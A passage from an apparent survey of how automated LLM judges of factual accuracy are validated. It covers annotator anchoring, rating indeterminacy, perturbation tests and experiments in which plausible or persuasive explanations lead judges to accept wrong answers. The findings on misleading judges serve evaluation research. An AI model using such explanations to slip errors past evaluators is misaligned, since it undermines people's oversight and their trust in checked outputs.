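People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An explanation can strengthen this effect. In the headline experiment, a wrong label changed beliefs more when a reason came with it. An adjudicator who reads a model's reason can therefore be swayed by it, much like a participant in a persuasion study.

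*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on anchoring with 410 annotators. The annotators marked which themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in quotes from community conversations. Without suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned were also chosen by a majority of annotators. With GPT-4's labels on screen, the share rose to between 81% and 87%.

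Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The average F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The annotators did not work any faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. Themes in a conversation are more open to interpretation than figures in a trial report, so the effect on factual labels could be smaller.

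#### Blind relabelling

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided this problem by hiding both the original labels and the models' labels from their experts. They took 640 examples from four factual-consistency datasets, and the experts relabelled those on which a group of language models disagreed with the original label. Between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The experts overturned 28% to 62% of the disputed labels, compared with 54% and 78% in the study by Atasoy and colleagues. Anchoring could explain part of that difference, but so could the different datasets and models.

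When the models were more than 95% confident in their label, the blind experts chose that label over two-thirds of the time, although they could not see the models' confidence. Their decisions were therefore not arbitrary, and many benchmark labels are wrong even in the judgment of experts whom no model influenced.

The corrections also changed the ranking of the nine judges. GPT-4 rose from third to first. DeBERTa-v3, a small model, fell from second to eighth, possibly because it was trained on labels with similar errors.

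Researchers who want both blind labels and the models' help can collect the blind labels first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) shows annotators a model's output only after their first judgement. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) also collects independent labels first, then shows annotators the judge's reasons for the labels they disagreed with. It warns against treating the annotators' later acceptance of those labels as independent agreement. A study of factual judges could report the labels from both rounds, and count a label as changed only if the annotator can point to a passage in the source that justifies the change.

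### Experts and lay raters

More careful reading does not help annotators who can't recognise an error when they see it. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared nine AI experts with 11 lay people. Both groups rated explanations of predictions about loans and diabetes risk. For each of 20 questions, they saw one answer built from a fixed template and one by a language model. Their instructions were to count any information missing from the context as incorrect, even if it was plausible. The average ratings of factual correctness, out of 5, were:

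| Raters and explanations | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all explanations | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Lay raters, all explanations | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Experts, explanations of SHAP charts | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Lay raters, explanations of SHAP charts | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts rated the model's text as less accurate than the template, but lay raters rated it slightly more accurate. Only the experts' difference was statistically significant, so the lay raters may have seen no difference. Both groups rated the model's text higher than the template on coherence, plausibility and usefulness.

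The experts may have given their lowest ratings because they were more likely than lay raters to notice when an explanation had a feature's effect backwards. The team had reversed the SHAP charts so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome, but the model's explanations sometimes followed the usual reading instead. For counterfactual explanations, experts again rated the model's text lower, while lay raters rated it higher, though not significantly.

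The ratings are still too inconsistent to validate an automatic judge. Agreement on factual correctness (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.02 among the experts and 0.04 among the lay raters, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three most consistent people in each group. In simulations for *AltRA-Test*, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

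Experts can agree much better when they have a clear question and a chance to discuss their answers. The two experts in the blind relabelling study gave yes-or-no verdicts on consistency. Their kappa was 0.49 before discussion and 0.85 after it, compared with 0.07 for crowd workers who labelled examples from the same datasets. The increase after discussion suggests that much of the experts' initial disagreement came from oversights or misreadings, although one expert may sometimes have deferred to the other.

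#### Evidence for raters who are not experts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared human raters with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and letting the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

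The team then gave the raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. The raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Showing them only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice. For labelling explanations, these results favour showing new annotators the relevant lines of the trial report without a model's verdict on them.

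### When more than one label is reasonable

Qualified people still disagree about some sentences after reading them carefully, such as "The drug prevents one heart attack in five". Some annotators may consider both labels reasonable and choose one only because the form requires it.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how forcing annotators to choose one label when more than one seems reasonable can distort a validation study. For example, 40 of 100 annotators might consider only "supported" reasonable, 30 only "unsupported", and 30 either label. If the last 30 all choose "supported", the vote is 70 to 30. A judge run 100 times might produce the same split of assessments but output "unsupported" whenever both labels are reasonable, making its vote 40 to 60. The majority labels would then conflict even though the judge's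 assessments of which labels are reasonable match the annotators'.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable, which gives a *response set*. Let *y*ᵢₖ be the share of response sets for item *i* that include label *k*, with *J* for the judge and *H* for the human raters. The difference between them over *n* items is:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\left(y^{J}_{ik} - y^{H}_{ik}\right)^2$$

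In the example, 70% of the judge's response sets include "supported" and 60% include "unsupported". The percentages are the same for the people's response sets, so the error is 0.

Forced choices alone are not enough to recover these response sets. A vote of 70 to 30 could equally come from 70 annotators who are certain of one label and 30 who are certain of the other. The simplest remedy is to add a third option, such as "maybe", and tell annotators to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. For datasets that already have forced choices, collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. Failing that, Guerdan and colleagues advise comparing the judge with the full distribution of human votes rather than the majority label.

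The choice of method can change which judge a developer picks. In a test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second from last when judges were ranked by forced choices, but Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral's did. Across 11 tasks, some on factual consistency, the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports losses of up to 31%. The existing datasets contained no human response sets, so the team simulated them under a range of assumptions. The losses are therefore estimates of how badly forced choices could mislead developers, and they don't show how often this happens.

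Keeping the full spread of ratings also risks treating oversights as differences of opinion, for example if 70 annotators pass the drug explanation because they overlooked the withdrawal and 30 flag it. *BayesJudge* (2026) tries to separate the two statistically for comparisons between two texts. It estimates how ambiguous each item is and how often each rater confuses one verdict with another, without needing a set of correct answers. It assumes that a rater makes the same kinds of mistake throughout, which may not hold for someone who knows medicine but not finance. For factual labels, asking annotators to discuss the item briefly or quote the supporting passage would probably distinguish oversights from real differences of opinion more reliably.

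#### Judges that seem to beat people on contested items

Human labellers often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Some researchers split their results by how much the labellers agreed, and on the most contested items the automatic judge sometimes seems to do better than people.

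*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that this apparent advantage can come from how agreement is measured. Studies often compare the judge with the median human rating but compare people with one another. Suppose two people rate an explanation 2 and 4, so the median is 3. A judge that answers 3 matches the median, while the two people are 2 points apart. A third person who answered 3 would have the same apparent advantage. Selecting contested items increases this advantage because it picks items on which those particular people happened to differ.

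A fairer comparison holds out one person at a time, as the alternative annotator test does. He et al. applied this to three sets of ratings of software, such as summaries of code. The judges that the original studies rated best all did worse than the held-out people overall. On contested code summaries, a person in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges.

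## Controlled experiments on the judges

Experimenters can avoid many of the problems with human labels by changing a text themselves, so that they know which version is worse. A perturbation test changes the facts and as little of the wording as possible. In the drug example, it might replace "20%" with "30%". A good judge's score should fall as the errors add up. An explanation test keeps the answer fixed and changes only its explanation. In the same example, it might show the judge the wrong verdict "true" with and without an argument for it. A good judge should be no more likely to accept a wrong answer because of the explanation.

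### Corrupting correct answers in steps

*Can We Trust the Judges?* ran a perturbation test on 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a correct answer of a few sentences. The procedure turned each answer into five versions:

1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer, which becomes level 0.
2. A parser picks out factual details, such as dates and quantities, and drops any that share words with the question.
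3. A language model ranks the details by importance, and the procedure keeps the top 80%.
4. The procedure divides these details into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor ones.
5. At each level from 1 to 4, a language model replaces one more group with plausible but wrong details. The errors accumulate, so level 4 contains all of them.

One sample answer describes US Independence Day. Level 1 changes the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and by level 4 the colonies have broken away from Spain instead of Britain.

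Six LLM judges compared each version with the correct answer and scored it from 1 to 5. The team also tested two claim-based pipelines. One came from RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents. It splits both texts into claims, checks them against each other with GPT-4o-mini, and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. The other is the team's cheaper combination of a language model and an entailment model, described earlier.

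The score should fall as the level rises, so the ideal correlation between them is −1:

| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's *τ* |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLM judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting with an entailment model (two versions) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

Every pipeline tracked the damage better than every LLM judge. The judge's size mattered less, since a judge with 14 billion parameters had the same Pearson correlation (−0.74) as one with 70 billion.

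#### Why the pipelines did better

The team suggests that the pipelines benefit from their explicit steps, but didn't test this. The design of the test probably explains part of the gap. Each level corrupts a further share of the details, and a claim-based score is roughly the share of claims that are still correct, so the corruption level and the score measure nearly the same thing. At level 4, about 20% of the details are still correct, and RAGAS's average score was about 0.2.

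A strict judge would do much worse on this test even if it made no mistakes. It would give level 0 a score of 1 and the other four levels a score of 0, because they all contain errors. These scores have a Pearson correlation of −0.71 with the level, and a Kendall's *τ*, adjusted for ties, of −0.63. The LLM judges' results are in the same range or better. Their rubric also made ties likely, because an answer with "multiple factual inaccuracies" gets a 2 whether it has four inaccuracies or eight.

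The result therefore favours pipelines for measuring how much of an explanation is wrong, for example when a developer compares two drafts. It is much weaker evidence about which method is better at detecting a single error. The judges are also old, since the experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper and the largest judge was Llama 3.3 70B.

### Artificial and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones because they can leave contradictions behind. The level 1 answer about Independence Day gives the date as 5 August but still uses the name "Fourth of July" and places Congress's vote on 2 July, "two days earlier". A judge could detect both contradictions without a reference.

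They may also be harder to detect, since one wrong date in an otherwise correct paragraph is easy to miss. They can also differ in kind from the errors this procedure creates. It replaces details but never adds a sentence, so it could turn the 20% fall into a 30% fall but could not produce the invented withdrawal. Because the test includes no added sentences, a judge could score perfectly on it and still accept unsupported additions.

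The number of errors is also a poor measure of how much harm they do. The sample answer responds to a question about who the United States won its independence from. The versions at levels 1 to 3 contain more and more errors but still name British rule, and only the level 4 version gets the answer wrong.

To check the planted errors, the team had a human expert corrupt the answers to 20 questions in the same way. Two evaluators compared the versions without knowing who had written which. In 68 of 80 comparisons, at least one evaluator rated both versions good. The model can therefore do this task about as well as an expert. But the expert was also inventing errors on request, so the comparison doesn't show that either set resembles the errors models make on their own. The paper also cites BUMP, a set of 889 summaries with one error each. BUMP's developers wrote the errors by hand because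 they found that model-written errors differed systematically from human-written ones.

A judge can also mark down a corrupted text for the wrong reason. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) checks for this by having a second model read the judge's stated reason. The reason counts as correct only if it names the planted error, so a general remark that the other answer is more accurate does not count.

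### Fixed answers with different explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran an explanation test on 14 judges that can read images as well as text. The questions were about medical scans, charts, and pictures that often cause models to hallucinate. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of them correctly and 96 wrongly. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The same answers appeared in four conditions:

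- with no explanation
- with a plain justification
- with the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer
- with a persuasive argument, in 82 versions based on 41 techniques

Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when the answers came with plain justifications, 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 29.9% with persuasive arguments. But their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

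Accuracy hardly changed because the judges also accepted more right answers. With plain justifications, the average judge rejected about 29 of the 96 wrong answers instead of 41, a loss of 12 correct verdicts. It accepted about 73 of the 84 right answers instead of 64, a gain of 9, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the loss.

#### Discriminability and decision criterion

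Signal detection theory can separate these two changes, as it did for people following advice. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions of wrong and right answers form two normal curves of equal width, and the judge accepts any answer whose impression is above a threshold. *Discriminability*, the *d′* used there, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The *decision criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means that the judge leans towards accepting. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *R* the share of right answers that it rejects:

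$$d' = z(W) - z(R) \qquad\qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(W) + z(R)\right]$$

Without explanations, *W* is 0.424 and *R* is 0.233. These convert to *z* values of −0.192 and −0.729, so *d′* is 0.54 and *c* is −0.46. With plain justifications, the *z* values are −0.533 and −1.146, so *d′* is 0.61 and *c* is −0.84. The table applies the same calculation to every condition, including two controls:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
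|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Control: generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Control: reasoning about another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

Cai and colleagues also calculated criterion and discriminability for each judge and then averaged them, with similar results. The criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, a clear effect. Discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is within the margin of error. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The team calls this *plausibility capture*.

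The judges may have lowered their standards, as the word "criterion" suggests, or each explanation may have made its answer look more correct by a fixed amount. Both would produce the same numbers, so the theory can't distinguish between them.

#### What the controls rule out

The generic control tests whether judges accept more answers just because there is more text. It adds a paragraph that refers to careful examination and key visual elements but mentions nothing specific. This paragraph moved the judges slightly towards rejection, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

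The other control attached reasoning about a different question from the same domain. The judges then rejected more than half of the right answers. They evidently noticed whether an explanation supported the answer, but did too little to check that support against the image.

The generic text also shows how many verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the explanation's content. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation, 36% to 39% passed when a plausible explanation was added. With generic text, 10% passed, so most of these reversals depended on the explanation's content.

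The judges in this experiment had to assess only the answer, so rejecting a right answer because of irrelevant reasoning was a mistake. It would be correct if they were judging explanations. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test of this second case, in which a model gives a correct answer with deliberately wrong reasoning and an evaluator decides whether both are correct.

#### Rhetoric and evidence

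Persuasive arguments were no better than plain justifications at keeping judges from rejecting wrong answers. To see whether stronger rhetoric had more effect, Cai and colleagues had three models rate each text from 1 to 5 for how far it relied on rhetoric rather than evidence. Plain justifications averaged 1.52, and the 41 persuasion techniques ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0. Across the techniques, the correlation between these ratings and the drop in the rejection rate for wrong answers was 0.00. Threats, rated highest, lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and packing the text with information, rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4.

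A likely reason is that the prompts for persuasive arguments required the model to keep the original evidence, so the versions differed mainly in presentation. Noise is a less likely explanation, because the three raters agreed closely and the judges' results were averaged. Single judges disagreed about which techniques worked (an intraclass correlation of about 0.14), but an average over 14 of them has a reliability of about 0.7, enough to reveal a strong relationship. The ratings covered a narrow range, so much heavier rhetoric might have a different effect. Within this range, a filter for persuasive language would not catch the explanations that mislead judges.

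### Judges that resisted

The effect varied widely between judges. The eight open models rejected about 20 points fewer of the wrong answers when an explanation came with them. InternVL3.5-8B fell from 41.7% to 10.4% with plain justifications. Four of the six proprietary models lost 4 to 13 points, and the other two improved:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | With plain justification |
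|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 of 96 | 65 of 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27 of 96 | 37 of 96 |

The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion moved slightly towards rejection, and by almost the same amount with generic text, so the content of the explanations had little influence on it. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its *d′* rose by 0.50 with plain justifications and by 0.29 with generic text, so the content can't account for all of the gain.

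GPT-5.6 Luna's resistance did not carry over to a second test of 120 questions about everyday photographs, where it rejected 75.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 70.8% with a plain justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate barely changed, from 92.5% to 90.8%. The team ran the proprietary models at their lowest reasoning settings, so they may perform better at higher settings.

Knowing the correct answer helped the judges reject wrong ones, but not always. The judges answered only 52% of the main questions correctly, so the team added 70 easy questions and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93% of the easy questions correctly, yet persuasive arguments still lowered the rate at which they rejected the wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

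### Remedies

Cai and colleagues also tried adding a single sentence to the judges' instructions. The table gives the mean rates for ten judges with persuasive arguments, and *d′* and *c* calculated from those rates:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Persuasive argument, no remedy | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
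| Told to be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Told to work out their own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |

The paper reports these improvements as relative gains of 25% and 13%. In absolute terms they are 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points, compared with the 15.8 points the judges had lost. Two warnings about the explanation and an instruction to summarise it first changed the rate by less than a point.

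The better remedies mostly moved the criterion back without helping the judges tell right answers from wrong ones, so the judges also rejected more right answers. The results also varied between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5% but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by a percentage point.

The instruction to work out an answer first may deserve a better test, because the same prompt told the judges to output only their verdict, so they had nowhere to write their own answer. In a separate experiment, six open judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Plain justifications then raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 points when they answered directly.

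A developer who only needs to know whether an answer is right can leave the explanation out of the judge's prompt, but this doesn't help when the explanation itself needs checking. Chatbots usually write the answer and explanation together, so separating them may require some editing. When the team merged the two into a single response, plain justifications raised the ratings of wrong answers by 22.7 points.

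### Text-only judging

Judges may be easier to mislead about images than about text, so these results might not apply to factual judging in general. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran a similar test without images in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Without a source or reference answer, judges assessed answers to factual and mathematical questions, shown either alone or with the reasoning that had led to them.

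One set contained 500 factual questions that Qwen3-8B, a small model, had answered, getting 116 right and 384 wrong. The paper gives each type of error as a share of all 500 answers. The table converts these to shares of the wrong or right answers and adds *d′* and *c*. Each cell gives the value without the reasoning, then with it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
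|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |

The weak judge accepted far more wrong answers, as the open models did in the image experiment. The stronger judges accepted fewer, and Tu and colleagues conclude that such judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors.

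The *d′* values don't support that conclusion for these questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter about both right and wrong answers, and neither became better at telling them apart. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but only because 77% of the answers were wrong, which favours a strict judge. If half the answers had been right, the same error rates would have lowered its accuracy from about 81% to 74%. Every judge's *d′* fell, but with only 116 right answers, none of the drops is clearly larger than chance could produce.

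The type of reasoning may explain why the stronger judges moved in the opposite direction from most judges in the image experiment. Qwen3-8B's raw reasoning often contains doubts. When it answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, its reasoning mentioned that some sources might give 1957, the correct year. A strong judge can reject an answer because of such doubts. The explanations in the image experiment were confident paragraphs of 80 to 100 words, closer to what a chatbot shows its users. Polished writing may matter in text-only judging too, since all the judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger writer than Qwen3-8B.

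Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning. Almost every judge then accepted fewer answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the beginning and to 39.2% when they came at the end. The answers had not changed, so the judges were reacting to how coherent the reasoning looked. Replacing the true sentences with false ones usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more false sentences did not consistently lower it more.

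Plausibility capture therefore extends to text for weak judges, but the evidence for strong judges is mixed. The strong judges in this study date from 2024 and 2025 and had to give their verdicts without reasoning first.

### Supplying the source

A factual-consistency judge normally checks claims against a source, such as the trial report. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much the source helps by running the same judges with and without it. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the balanced accuracy of three judges was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, not far above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest but did much worse without the source than the cheapest did with it.

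Giving a judge more material can also make it less accurate. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on news summaries. It flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article, 31% with the article, and 70% when they added a correct summary written by a person. A good summary leaves out many true details, and the judge apparently treated those details as unsupported. Similarly, if a developer gives the judge a reference fact-check along with the trial report, the judge might flag the enrolment figure because the fact-check doesn't mention it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

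Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

Kumar and colleagues did not vary the explanations, so their results don't show that a source protects a judge from plausible explanations. The image experiment is more direct evidence because the image was the source. Cai and colleagues repeated the test with blank images for 11 of the judges. Without explanations, *d′* calculated from the mean rates was 0.14 with a blank image and 0.46 with the real one. Adding a plain justification lowered *c* by 0.61 with a blank image and by 0.48 with the real one. The real image made the judges much more discerning but removed only about a fifth of the shift towards acceptance.

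A written source might protect judges better, because a judge can match a claim to a particular sentence. Kumar and colleagues found that numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite them for every error it reported reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss in the errors found. A developer could also require a citation for every claim the judge accepts, to guard against explanations that are plausible but false. A judge checking the invented withdrawal would find no sentence in the trial report to cite.
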